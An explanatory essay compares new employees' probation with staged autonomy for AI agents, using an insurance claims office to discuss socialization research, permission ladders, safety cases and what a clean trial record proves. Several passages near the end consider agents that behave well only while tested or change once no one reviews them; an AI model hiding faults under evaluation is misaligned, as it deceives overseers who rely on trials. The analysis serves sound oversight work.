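# Probation as learning for new employees and as testing for deployed AI models

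## What are employee probation and staged autonomy for AI models?

Probation is an initial period of employment in which the employer assesses a new employee and can dismiss them more easily. Researchers and developers now propose a similar arrangement, called staged autonomy, for AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent starts with narrow permissions, people check its work, and its permissions widen in steps as its record of acceptable behaviour grows. Unlike a new employee, who learns the job during probation, the model inside an agent usually does not change while it is being tested.

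Suppose an insurer hires a new claims handler and, in the same week, sets up an AI agent to work on the same household claims. A supervisor reviews every decision either of them makes before any money is paid. In the first week, both approve a claim for a kitchen floor ruined by a slow leak, and the supervisor reverses both decisions because the policy covers burst pipes but excludes gradual damage. When the next leak claim comes in, the handler remembers the correction and asks for a plumber's report first. She also learns from a colleague over lunch that the firm likes to phone elderly customers before sending them a refusal. The agent handles the next leak claim in a new session. Unless someone has added the supervisor's correction to the text the agent receives, it is as likely to approve that claim as it was the first time.

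### Filtering and socialization

The supervisor is gathering evidence on whether to keep the handler while also training her to become an employee worth keeping. Probation that only gathered evidence would be a filter, a trial that can accept, restrict or reject a candidate but does not change them. The teaching is called socialization, the process by which a newcomer learns an organization's tasks, roles and norms and becomes an insider.

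The teaching and testing functions of probation conflict slightly. Each time a supervisor corrects a new claims handler, her work improves, but her earlier decisions become a less reliable guide to her later ones. If the supervisor didn't correct her for three months, her decisions would better show the ability she had when hired, but she would end up a worse claims handler.

Employers rely on socialization more than their lists of passwords and permissions suggest. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) points out that an employee who is able and authorized to do something may still hold back because the circumstances are unusual or the matter needs a second opinion. According to Shajari, AI agents do not inherently internalize organizational norms or respond to career incentives, so an employer cannot assume they will show the same restraint.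 Developers do train dispositions into their models, some of which resemble professional caution, but a model cannot learn a particular employer's norms merely by working there.

Institutions weight teaching and testing very differently. A craft apprenticeship exists mainly to teach. Probation in the United States federal government is mainly a test, and became more so in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14284, the White House's *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (2025). The order describes probation as a tool for assessing the fitness of new employees and states that agencies kept poor performers whom they should have screened out. It reversed the default, so that under a new Civil Service Rule XI, a probationer's service ends on the last day of the period unless the agency certifies, within the preceding 30 days, that finalizing the appointment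 advances the public interest.

The employee bears the burden of showing why the job should continue. The agency head may weigh the agency's needs and goals as well as the employee's performance and conduct, so a probationer whose work is faultless can still lose the job because the agency has no use for the post. Teaching hardly appears in the order, which provides only that an official meet the employee once, "to the extent practicable" and at least 60 days before probation ends, to discuss the employee's performance and the agency's needs. New federal employees may still receive training, since agencies can provide it without an executive order, but the order's emphasis indicates that its drafters thought probation was failing as a test.

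The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, wrote in its guidance on the order that Congress took a similar view in 1978, when lawmakers thought it inappropriate to restrict an agency's power to dismiss someone who performs unacceptably during probation (OPM, 2025). A later rule, OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026), took effect on September 2, 2026, and moved appeals from a separate body, the Merit Systems Protection Board, to OPM itself. Only some probationers may appeal, and they must claim either discrimination over party politics or marital status, or a faulty procedure in a dismissal based on something from before the appointment. An appeal will not correct a supervisor's misjudgment of the work, because the process offers no forum for disputing a performance assessment (OPM, *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period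 Appeals Frequently Asked Questions*).

Under Rule XI, earlier federal service counts toward the probationary period only if the employee did the same line of work in the same agency, with at most one break of up to 30 days. Someone promoted to supervisor for the first time serves a new probation in that role. Even a system built around filtering employees therefore treats passing probation as evidence about a person in a particular job.

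### What happens to a model in use

A language model like the one inside the claims agent is a very large calculation that combines input text with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to produce a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training, a separate program repeatedly runs the calculation on examples, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer stops that program at release. Ordinary use runs only the calculation, so processing even a million claims does not change the weights. A model whose weights stay fixed during use is called a static model.

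The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers improve their models in separate phases: they collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and replace the old one. Until then, a coding assistant can repeat the same mistake on a team's code even after a hundred corrections. The advantage of freezing is that customers use the same model that testers examined, so the test results hold until the next version arrives. But the Initiative acknowledges that providers disclose little about how often they update their models, and a customer may not know whether the model has changed between Monday and Friday. The insurer's agent could be a different model at the end of the trial than at the start, even if nobody at the insurer had taught it anything.

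Experience can have lasting effects on an AI system outside its weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of continual learning, which is change in a system's behaviour that comes from its experience after deployment.

| Level | Where the experience goes | How long the effect lasts | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|---|
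| In-context | The context: the text the model receives in the current session | Until the session ends | The supervisor explains the leak rule, and the agent applies it to the remaining claims in that session |
| Storage-based | An external memory that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions, while the entry stays there and the system retrieves it | The agent saves the leak rule as a note and looks it up next week |
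| Parameter-based | The weights themselves | Across sessions, until further training alters it | A training program changes the model after the correction, and no note is necessary |

In-context learning is "learning" only in a loose sense, since nothing survives the session. Changes to stored notes or weights do persist. Someone can delete a stored note if it is wrong, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

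Pacchiardi and colleagues say that in-context learning and memory features are already widely used, while weight changes after deployment are still being researched. The Initiative agreed in January 2026 that frontier models, the most capable ones, were not yet learning through weight changes at scale. So a company that takes on an AI agent in late 2026 can expect it to use context and can often give it a memory, but should not expect its weights to change between versions. Some specialized products may update their weights during use, so a buyer would want to ask whether a given product does.

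### Widening permissions in stages

What an agent can do is separate from what it is allowed to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and grades it by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who watches it. A highly capable agent can rank lowest on this scale if it must consult someone before every action.

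Other proposals concern the movement between levels. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, who work at a start-up called Pheo, give an unusually explicit set of rules. Their agent first only observes. It then drafts work in a sandbox, where a person reviews 100% of the output, then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It climbs this ladder separately for each skill. Let *W* be a window of *N* consecutive outputs, and let *c(x)* equal 1 if a person had to correct output *x* and 0 if not. The correction rate is

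ρ(*W*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c(x)*

After the sandbox stage, each promotion requires that ρ in the current window be lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed threshold, and that a person record an authorization. If a validated automatic quality score exists, enough outputs must also pass it. The skill drops back a tier automatically when corrections rise past a limit. With windows of 100 claims and a threshold of 0.05, an agent that went from 12 corrections to 3 over three windows would satisfy both conditions on ρ.

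Because the rule requires improvement, an agent that made no mistakes from its first day would never qualify. Its rate would be 0 in every window and could not fall. A static model without memory, working through a steady supply of similar claims, would pass only by luck. The rule makes sense for Weber and Taneja's own design, which stores each correction and retrieves it in later sessions, so its rate can be expected to fall. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) requires only demonstrated reliability before each step, so its framework could promote an agent that never changed as well as one that improved.

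A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend occasionally inserting test cases to see whether the reviewer catches them. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with another AI model as judge. It measured the quality of drafts but did not test whether agents promoted under the rule later deserve the trust.

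How much autonomy the claims agent should have depends on the stakes as well as its record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions for routine, reversible, low-stakes tasks based on a certification or a good reputation score, and would tie permissions to the current risk in fields such as healthcare. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels of permitted autonomy and predicts that most real applications will stay within the lowest three, where people can still interrupt the agent and reverse what it did. If that prediction is right, the insurer's agent may stay on probation for as long as it is used.

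Developers can also withdraw permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring and then restored limited access. An employee might have learned from similar mistakes herself, but here the developer learned from them and changed the system.

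### Why cite a clean record?

Before the insurer takes the supervisor off most claims, someone may have to justify the change. One way is to make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. Here, the main assertion might be that the agent can settle water-damage claims under $1,000 without prior review. The argument would break that down into smaller assertions, each with its own evidence.

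Some of those smaller claims can rest on what the agent cannot do. For example, if the payment system blocks any transfer above $1,000, the agent cannot make one. But such limits soon stop being enough, because an agent that can pay honest claims can also pay dishonest ones. The argument then has to depend on propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it can do several things. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests taking propensities into account.

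A developer might use the trial record here. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, explains that propensities are hard to measure in a laboratory because realistic tests are hard to build. A trial on live claims avoids this problem because the customers and the money are real. There is also some evidence that tendencies carry over from one set of tasks to another. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) shifted the propensities of six model families in one direction or the other, then estimated how strong those propensities were. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensities with capabilities improved the predictions.

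Their method assumes that each task has an ideal range for a tendency such as caution. A claims handler can pay fraudsters through too little caution or refuse honest customers through too much, so a score that always rewards more caution would miss the second error. The result gives a developer some reason to treat past behaviour as a guide to later behaviour. However, it comes from benchmarks and from tendencies that the researchers induced, and predicting how a model will handle claims unsupervised from three months of supervised work is a larger extrapolation.

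Suppose that the handler and the agent both finish their third month with 200 decisions and no corrections. The handler made many mistakes in her first month, and each kind stopped after someone explained the rule to her. The agent's mistakes also stopped, perhaps because the insurer rewrote its instructions, the provider swapped in a new version, or winter ended and the difficult leaks stopped coming in. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that even when an agent has a memory, its memory store can change or its score can rise without any durable change in later behaviour. The same clean record may therefore belong to a candidate who learned or to one whom the firm only observed, so it is unclear whether the insurer is entitled to expect the same of both when a type of claim arrives that neither has handled before.

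## What do new employees learn during probation?

By her third month, the claims handler can recognize gradual water damage without looking up the policy. She also knows which payments she may approve alone, which colleague understands plumbers' reports, and that people will help her if she asks. Researchers who study socialization measure these achievements separately. Role clarity is understanding what the job requires. Task mastery, which some studies call self-efficacy, is the newcomer's confidence that she has the skills to do it. Social acceptance means having built relationships with established colleagues, whom researchers call insiders.

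*Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) tested what has become the standard model of how new employees adjust. In the model, a new employee is uncomfortable not knowing what counts as good work or whom to ask, so she looks for information. Her employer can also supply it through training, a timetable and experienced colleagues. As she learns what people expect of her, she guesses less, gains confidence from getting things right and settles into the group. The model predicts that she will then perform better, feel more satisfied and committed, and be less likely to leave.

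However, uncertainty reduction does not easily explain why a newcomer comes to feel accepted. In *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2024) therefore add theories that treat support, confidence and friendships as resources, where having one makes it easier to gain others. For example, a handler who gets on with one experienced colleague soon has someone who can introduce her to the fraud team.

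### How employers teach newcomers

Van Maanen and Schein's *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977), which later researchers cite in its 1979 version, gives the usual description of what employers do. It lists six choices, each between two extremes.

| Choice | One extreme in the claims office | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Eight new handlers start together and take the same course | One handler starts alone |
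| Formal or informal | She trains away from live claims | She learns at her desk while working |
| Sequential or random | She learns glass, then water, then fire claims | She takes whatever comes in |
| Fixed or variable | She knows she will get her own claims after six weeks | She gets them when somebody decides she is ready |
| Serial or disjunctive | An experienced handler shows her how to do the job | She has no role model |
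| Investiture or divestiture | The firm values what she brings from her years as a nurse | The firm wants her to drop her old habits |

Researchers call the first extreme of each pair institutionalized and the second individualized. *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) gives military basic training and Disney's "Traditions 101" course as examples of institutionalized socialization. At the individualized extreme, newcomers succeed or fail without help.

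Cable and colleagues explain how basic training came to be grouped with investiture, the tactic of affirming a newcomer's identity, although the two seem an odd match. Van Maanen and Schein had thought that an employer might deliberately use individualized tactics to build on what a recruit already had to offer. In a questionnaire published in 1986, Jones moved investiture to the institutionalized end of the scale and treated the individualized end as an absence of effort. Most later research used that questionnaire. Researchers who find that structured socialization works better may therefore be comparing employers who made an effort with employers who made none.

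### How closely does learning predict performance?

The 2007 review by Bauer and colleagues pooled 70 samples of newcomers and generally supported the standard model. The 2024 review found 256 eligible studies and analysed 183 of them. It included only studies whose participants had been in the job for 12 months or less when first surveyed. At the first survey, the average newcomer was 28 and had been in the job for nearly three months. The average study followed its participants for almost six more months. Most were well educated, and few worked in manual jobs.

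To combine the studies, the reviewers converted each correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

then took a weighted average of the *z* values and converted it back. The conversion makes correlations easier to average, because their sampling errors become lopsided as they approach 1 or −1. Wherever at least three studies had measured a relationship, the reviewers also allowed its true strength to vary between workplaces.

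Institutionalized tactics correlated with the measures of adjustment at between .24 and .40. Tactics that gave newcomers role models and personal support did best, at up to .47. Grouping newcomers together and training them away from the job had a correlation of only .10 with task mastery. The newcomer's own information seeking correlated at .25 with social acceptance, .23 with role clarity and .19 with task mastery, all somewhat higher than in 2007. The second half of the model, from adjustment to later outcomes, looked like this:

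| Later outcome | Role clarity | Task mastery | Social acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | .38 | .32 | .42 |
| Commitment to the organization | .33 | .25 | .40 |
| Job performance | .23 | .38 | .35 |
| Intention to leave | −.25 | −.14 | −.27 |
| Actually leaving | −.09 | −.10 | −.12 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Task mastery therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in performance, and social acceptance for less than 2% of the variation in who leaves. These relationships are useful to a personnel department deciding how to train 500 people, but much less useful to a supervisor who wants to know whether one handler will work out.

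Social acceptance also overlaps with the other measures, since a confident handler who understands her job may find it easier to make friends at work. The reviewers therefore fitted a path model, which estimates each relationship while holding the other variables in the model constant. Its coefficients give the expected change in one variable, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation. The coefficient with performance, as rated by other people, was .26 for task mastery and .21 for social acceptance. Role clarity no longer had a significant relationship with performance. Among employees who are equally confident and equally well integrated, those who know the rules better may be no better at the job.

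A path model also estimates effects that pass through an intermediate step, by multiplying the coefficients for each step. Mentoring and support from insiders had coefficients of .12 to .27 with the three kinds of adjustment. Even at .27, the estimated effect of mentoring on performance through social acceptance would be .27 × .21, or about .06 of a standard deviation. Bauer and colleagues call mentoring and support arguably the most important contributor to successful onboarding because it was related to every outcome they examined, but its estimated effect on performance through any single route is small.

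These data also don't justify the word "effect". The reviewers point out that the standard questionnaire on tactics records how newcomers perceive their employer, and studies often survey only one person per organization. If one handler reports excellent training and another reports none, they may work for different kinds of employer or may have experienced similar training differently. Only 40% of the studies used sources besides the newcomers. Someone who is enjoying a new job will probably rate the training, her colleagues and her own abilities generously, and those ratings will correlate even if none of the three affected the others.

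Following people over time helps to establish what came first, but being a quick learner could still explain why someone finds the training clear, wins over her colleagues and performs well. Bauer and colleagues note that researchers have rarely examined general cognitive ability in newcomers' adjustment, but they found that proactive personality, a tendency to take the initiative, predicted all three kinds of adjustment. When the path model accounted for proactive personality and the other variables, information seeking predicted only social acceptance, with a coefficient of .11. Some of the apparent benefit of asking questions may therefore come from other traits of the people who ask them.

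Some of these relationships also differ between countries, though most of those the reviewers tested do not. Task mastery correlated with performance at .46 in countries the reviewers class as collectivist and hierarchical, such as China and Greece, and at .21 in those they class as individualist and egalitarian, such as the United States and Australia. The correlation between information seeking and task mastery was .28 in the first group and .06 in the second, so an American insurer cannot assume that handlers will become more capable because they ask more questions.

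### Do newcomers change, or do the misfits leave?

Suppose the insurer hires ten handlers, six careful and four careless, and three of the careless ones leave within three months. The share of careful handlers rises from 60% to 86%, although nobody has become more careful. A manager who compared the group at the start and end of the period might well credit training for the rise.

To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to measure people when they arrive and then follow them over time. Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, did this with 171 entry-level auditors at eight of the largest American public accounting firms, comparing each auditor's values with the firm's. She found some support for both explanations. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's adjusted to it more quickly, and those who went through the most vigorous socialization ended up fitting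 its values better than the others. Recruits whose values fit best were also the most satisfied and stayed longest, so departures would have made the remaining group more uniform even if the firms had taught their recruits nothing.

Chatman's result makes it unlikely that departures alone explain the apparent effect of socialization. It does not rule out selection, because auditors who were already growing to like the firm may have sought out more of the activities that count as vigorous socialization. Chatman also studied values, and an auditor can share a firm's values but still do the accounts badly.

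An experiment can show more, because the researchers decide which kind of socialization each newcomer receives. Cable and colleagues ran one at a large outsourcing company in India. The first group of newcomers received an introduction focused on their own strengths and what they were like at their best. The second received one about the pride of belonging to the company, and the third received the company's usual introduction, which was mostly skills training. Six months later, the first group had higher customer satisfaction and had kept more of its members than either of the others.

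This result more likely came from the introduction changing how people worked than from differences in who left. If weaker employees are more likely to leave, the group that lost the fewest people should have kept the most weak ones, yet its customers were the most satisfied. However, every group received some kind of introduction, so the experiment provides little evidence about how newcomers would have done without one.

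The same paper reports a laboratory experiment with similar results, but the field experiment deserves more weight. Cable and Staats state on Many Co-Authors' web page about the origin of the paper's data, *Breaking Them In Or Eliciting Their Best?*, that Gino took no part in collecting the field data. Cable adds that the authors still have those data and have replicated the results, but cannot publish the data because of an agreement with the company. Gino led the collection of the laboratory data, and neither Cable nor Staats has ever had access to the raw files.

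The evidence supports a modest version of the usual belief about probation. A handler at the insurer who is doing well after six months has probably changed since she arrived, and how the firm treated her in her first weeks probably contributed. But some of the qualities her supervisor likes were there on her first day, and some of the team's improvement comes from people having left.

### Newcomers learn the unofficial rules too

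A new claims handler watches what experienced colleagues do, notices what earns approval and adjusts. She could learn a bad habit this way as easily as she learns to phone elderly customers before refusing a claim. *Police Socialization* tracked the job attitudes of new officers in a large urban police department over their first period of employment. It describes a fast and powerful process that left them with a "lay low, don't make waves" approach to police work.

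An officer who has learned to lay low may well have an excellent record because she avoids situations that lead to complaints, and a superior who reads her file could mistake this for good judgment. An officer with this outlook might also decide not to report a dishonest partner, but the study measured attitudes, not how often officers broke rules or covered for colleagues who did.

In the claims office, suppose that the experienced handlers approve anything under $300 without opening the photographs, because nobody ever audits those claims. The new handler sits beside one of them and picks up the shortcut within a week. Her decisions come quickly and match everyone else's. If the supervisor takes the same shortcut when reviewing her work, the supervisor will not correct her, and the clean record will show only that the two of them share a habit. (Models can pick up bad habits from their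 users as well, if developers retrain them on what those users reward.)

Well-organized socialization may make such habits harder to dislodge. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Those who reported more institutionalized tactics were more satisfied and committed, less stressed and less inclined to quit. They were also less likely to try to change how the job was done, or to succeed in changing it. That trade-off suits an employer with good procedures, but an employer whose handlers ignore the photographs has more need of newcomers who ask why the photographs are ignored.

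The graduates who rated their own performance highest reported more individualized socialization, but the 2024 review found a positive indirect link between institutionalized tactics and performance as rated by others. People who had to work things out for themselves may have become better at the job, or only prouder of what they managed.

Newcomers can also comply with an organization's values without internalizing them. Cable and colleagues warn that such employees are less likely to do useful things that aren't required of them. For example, one handler phones an elderly customer because she thinks a refusal by letter would be unkind, and another phones because the supervisor checks the call log. Their records are identical after three months, so to tell them apart, the supervisor would have to look for occasions when phoning was inconvenient and nobody was likely to check.

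### Learning from the person who can dismiss you

New employees who ask for more feedback generally adjust better. In the 2024 review, they understood their roles better, had greater mastery of their tasks and were more socially accepted, with correlations of .21 to .32. Bauer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues, which found that seeking information and feedback was more closely related to task mastery and role clarity than to fitting in socially.

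During probation, however, the best person to ask is often the one who will decide whether the newcomer stays. A question about gradual damage gets the handler an answer, but it also tells the supervisor that she did not know. She has to weigh that against the risk of getting the claim wrong and being caught. If she cares only about keeping her job, she will ask when

*q* < *e* × *d* × *m*

Here *q* is how much she thinks asking would raise her chance of dismissal, *e* is the chance she makes an error if she does not ask, *d* is the chance the supervisor notices the error, and *m* is how much a noticed error would raise her chance of dismissal.

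Suppose she puts *q* at half a percentage point, *e* at 20% and *m* at five points. While the supervisor reviews every claim, *d* is 1, so staying silent loses her one point on average and she should ask. If the supervisor reviews only three claims in ten, staying silent loses her 0.3 points and she should keep quiet. The insurer would still prefer her to ask, since it pays for the errors whether or not anyone notices them. Real employees also care about doing the job properly, and some supervisors think better of people who ask. But a newcomer who expects to be judged harshly for asking has a reason to hide the gaps in her knowledge that the supervisor most needs to know about.

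When a new claims handler guesses instead of asking, she learns less and probation becomes a weaker test. She misses an explanation that would have helped with later claims, and her supervisor finds out less about how well she recognizes the limits of her own knowledge. A handler who asks about the six strangest claims out of 200 has shown good judgment. If she asks about none of them and gets all six right, the supervisor cannot tell whether she is exceptionally able or guessed.

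Insecurity could also have the opposite effect. In the standard model, newcomers look for answers because uncertainty makes them uncomfortable, and a handler who might lose her job in three months has every reason to learn it quickly. The correlations on feedback seeking do not show which effect is stronger, because they do not compare newcomers who are easy to dismiss with those who are not.

Research on trust offers some indirect evidence. Newcomers who saw their organization as fair and trustworthy had better role clarity, task mastery and social acceptance, with correlations of .24 to .35, each based on five studies or fewer. Bauer and colleagues also describe a study by van der Werff and Buckley that tracked newcomers' trust in their colleagues. The newcomers' willingness to talk honestly about their feelings grew in bursts, with plateaus between them. If people become candid about their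 mistakes in the same uneven way, many newcomers on probation are expected to be candid before they are ready.

Undermining by insiders correlated negatively with newcomers' adjustment, from −.39 to −.50. These correlations were among the largest in the review, but they again came from only a few studies. A nervous newcomer may sometimes mistake a supervisor's corrections for undermining.

One sensible response is to give the newcomer someone to ask who has no say in the decision. The colleague who told the handler over lunch about elderly customers was useful partly because she was safe to talk to. The findings on mentoring are consistent with this idea but don't test it, because the review groups together many kinds of support from insiders and doesn't separate mentors who assess newcomers from those who don't. If the handler takes all her difficult questions to a colleague who keeps them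 private, she will learn more, but the insurer will be less able to judge her from her official record.

### How much of this does probation cause?

Socialization can happen without a formal trial, but it usually overlaps with probation, so it is easy to mistake the results of one for those of the other. *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* describes socialization as happening at school, in a graduate's first job, on a move to another department or rank, and again with every new employer. A handler with 20 years' service who transfers to the fraud team has to learn its routines, its jokes and what counts there as a suspicious receipt, even if nobody is considering whether to dismiss her.

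To find out what probation itself contributes, researchers would have to compare similar newcomers with the same job, training and supervision who differed only in how easily their employer could dismiss them. The big reviews do not make that comparison. They cover people in their first year of a job regardless of contract, and Bauer and colleagues say they had too few studies to test whether employment arrangements changed the results. The experiment in India varied what newcomers heard at the start, but not their terms of employment.

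Probation could still help people learn. A deadline may force a busy supervisor to read a newcomer's work and discuss it with her, and the prospect of dismissal may make the newcomer pay closer attention. But an employer could schedule the same reviews for someone with a permanent contract. Easier dismissal clearly makes it cheaper to choose which employees to keep, and it would do so even if nobody learned anything.

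The length of probation also suits the employer's need to decide better than the employee's need to learn. Cable and colleagues estimate that full socialization takes six months or more. In a survey by Capitano and colleagues, included in the 2024 review, experts in 35 occupations thought that task mastery was the slowest part of a newcomer's adjustment and took longer in more complex occupations. Boswell and colleagues, cited in the same review, found that job satisfaction rose after people started a new job, peaked at around three months and then declined. An insurer that decides after three months may therefore be assessing the handler when she is happiest in the job and still some way from mastering it.

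## What can probation show if the candidate does not change?

Even if the claims handler learned nothing in three months and decided her 200th claim exactly as she would have decided her first, her probation would still help the insurer decide whether she was good enough to keep. Economists call this sorting. The economist Weiss uses the word for both signalling, in which people reveal their ability through what they choose to do, and screening, in which an employer sets a requirement for applicants. In his example, students stay at school partly to impress employers, and employers demand a minimum of schooling.

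### Who applies for a job with probation?

Probation can sort people both before and after they start work. *A Sorting Model of Labor Contracts*, a working paper that Wang and Weiss published under another title in 1998, assumes that workers know how productive they are and that firms have to test them to find out. The firm dismisses everyone who fails the test if hiring costs nothing and the results are irrelevant to other employers, but it may keep some or all of them if hiring is costly.

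*Learning-by-Employing* (Camargo and Pastorino, 2013) explains how a probationary test can keep weaker workers from taking the job. When pay and job security depend on passing, someone who expects to fail has little to gain by joining. The paper also describes a model by Bull and Tedeschi in which the firm monitors workers closely during probation and adjusts its length to deter people who especially dislike hard work.

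To see how this might work, let *s* be an applicant's estimate of her chance of passing, *g* what she gains from the job if she passes, and *L* what she loses if the firm dismisses her. She should prefer the job with probation when

*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *L*

Suppose a job with probation pays $4,000 more than a similar one without it, and dismissal would cost the candidate $20,000 in lost pay and time. She should take the job only if she thinks her chance of passing is above 83%.

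Loh (1994), in *Employment Probation as a Sorting Mechanism*, looked for this kind of self-selection in a 1982 survey of employers by the National Center for Research in Vocational Education. Workers who took jobs with probation tended to be more efficient and less likely to quit than those who took jobs without it. Loh argues that people who doubt their ability, or who think they may soon leave, don't apply for jobs with probation, while more confident people apply because those jobs commonly pay more.

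The survey results fit that explanation, but higher pay could attract better applicants and discourage quitting even if nobody considered probation. Employers who use probation may also be more careful about whom they hire. The survey is more than 40 years old, so the size of any effect today is unknown.

If Loh is right, the insurer benefits from probation before the supervisor has read any decisions. Suppose 100 people are looking for claims work and 20 of them are careless. If probation deters half of the careless ones and none of the others from applying, the share of careless applicants falls from 20% to 11%.

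The insurer gets no such help with the agent, which didn't consider its chances and decide to apply. The insurer picked it from a list of products, and it would have been on that list whether or not it suited the work. The vendor did make a choice, and if it offers to refund every claim its agent wrongly pays during the trial, that is somewhat encouraging. But the offer reflects only the vendor's opinion of its product, and a vendor desperate for customers might make it anyway.

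### What a clean record does to the odds

With no self-selection to go on, the insurer has to learn about the agent from the trial and from whatever it knew beforehand. Assume for simplicity that there are only two kinds of agent. Good ones make a mistake on 0.1% of claims and bad ones on 2%, and before the trial the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a bad one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the agent is bad after *n* claims without a mistake:

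P(bad | *n* clean claims) = (0.1 × 0.98ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.98ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ)

A bad agent has a 1.8% chance of getting through 200 claims without a mistake, and a good one has an 82% chance. The clean record therefore reduces the chance that the agent is bad from 10% to about 0.24%. (An insurer that rejected every agent with even one mistake would also turn away 18% of the good ones.)

This result depends on bad agents making mistakes at their usual rate during the trial. If a bad agent behaves like a good one whenever someone is testing it, both kinds are equally likely to produce a clean record, so the chance that the agent is bad stays at 10% after 200 claims or 200,000. If bad agents made no mistakes at all during the trial, they would be slightly more likely than good agents to produce a clean record, and the chance would rise to 12%.

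Most insurers would assume something in between. The table shows the chance that the agent is bad under three assumptions.

| Claims without a mistake | No bad agents behave better during the trial | One in ten behaves like a good agent during the trial | All of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 4.1% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.24% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 500 | Less than 0.001% | 1.1% | 10% |

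If one bad agent in ten hides its faults during trials, the first 200 claims catch most of the bad agents that a trial can catch. Another 300 claims add little, because nearly all the bad agents that pass the first 200 are the ones hiding their faults. An insurer worried about those agents would do better to spend its money on other kinds of evidence than on a longer trial.

### Do employees behave differently once they are safe?

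People can behave better while an employer is deciding whether to keep them. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) tracked weekly absences over a year among 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. These employees had no protection against dismissal for their first 12 weeks. Absence rose significantly once the protection began, particularly among men. An earlier version of the paper reported that weekly absence more than doubled.

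The timing suggests that the protection itself caused the increase in days off. Ichino and Riphahn found a sudden jump, and they argue that the rise would have been gradual if new employees had been finding out what their colleagues got away with or feeling less need to impress anyone.

The study covers one bank, and days of absence are a crude measure of how well people work. Some employees may have come to work with flu during probation, in which case staying home when sick afterwards was more sensible. Still, a manager who used the first 12 weeks to predict attendance for the rest of the year would have been too optimistic, even though the attendance records were accurate.

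Effort during a trial can also make it more informative. In Camargo and Pastorino's model, neither the firm nor the worker knows at first whether the worker is able. An able worker does well with probability α if she makes no effort and α + η if she does, while a less able one never does well. If α is 30%, η is 40% and the worker initially has a 50% chance of being able, a poor result lowers that chance to 41% if she made no effort and to 23% if she did.

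Camargo and Pastorino use "probation" for a period in which the firm promises not to dismiss the worker. They find that this promise is worthwhile only if effort takes time to produce results, because a worker who might be dismissed next month has little reason to start work that won't show results until next year. This is compatible with the Italian result, where security apparently reduced effort. The bank's employees became secure after they had passed probation, but the worker in the model is secure only until the firm decides whether to keep her, so she still has a reason to work hard.

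The agent doesn't gain job security when the trial ends, and its weights are the same in week 13 as in week 12. Its behaviour could still change with its context, for instance if the text it receives reveals that nobody is reviewing its decisions any more. The insurer therefore has to ask how the agent's inputs change when the trial ends, rather than whether the agent has become complacent.

### How low a failure rate can the record support?

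Real agents don't come in two kinds, and the insurer may have no idea what failure rates to expect. The rule of three doesn't require any prior assumption about those rates. If a candidate completes *n* independent, representative tasks with no failures, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound comes from the chance that a candidate with failure rate *p* completes all *n* tasks, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*.

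Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They give it for *n* above 30. For the insurer, 200 clean claims put the failure rate below about 1.5%. If the agent handles 10,000 claims a year, that would allow up to 150 mistakes.

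That conclusion is much weaker than the Bayesian one, which made a failure rate of 0.1% almost certain. The Bayesian conclusion was stronger because the insurer had assumed that the rate was either 0.1% or 2%, so once 2% looked unlikely, only 0.1% remained. The rule of three also allows for an agent that fails on 1% of claims, which would have a 13% chance of a clean trial.

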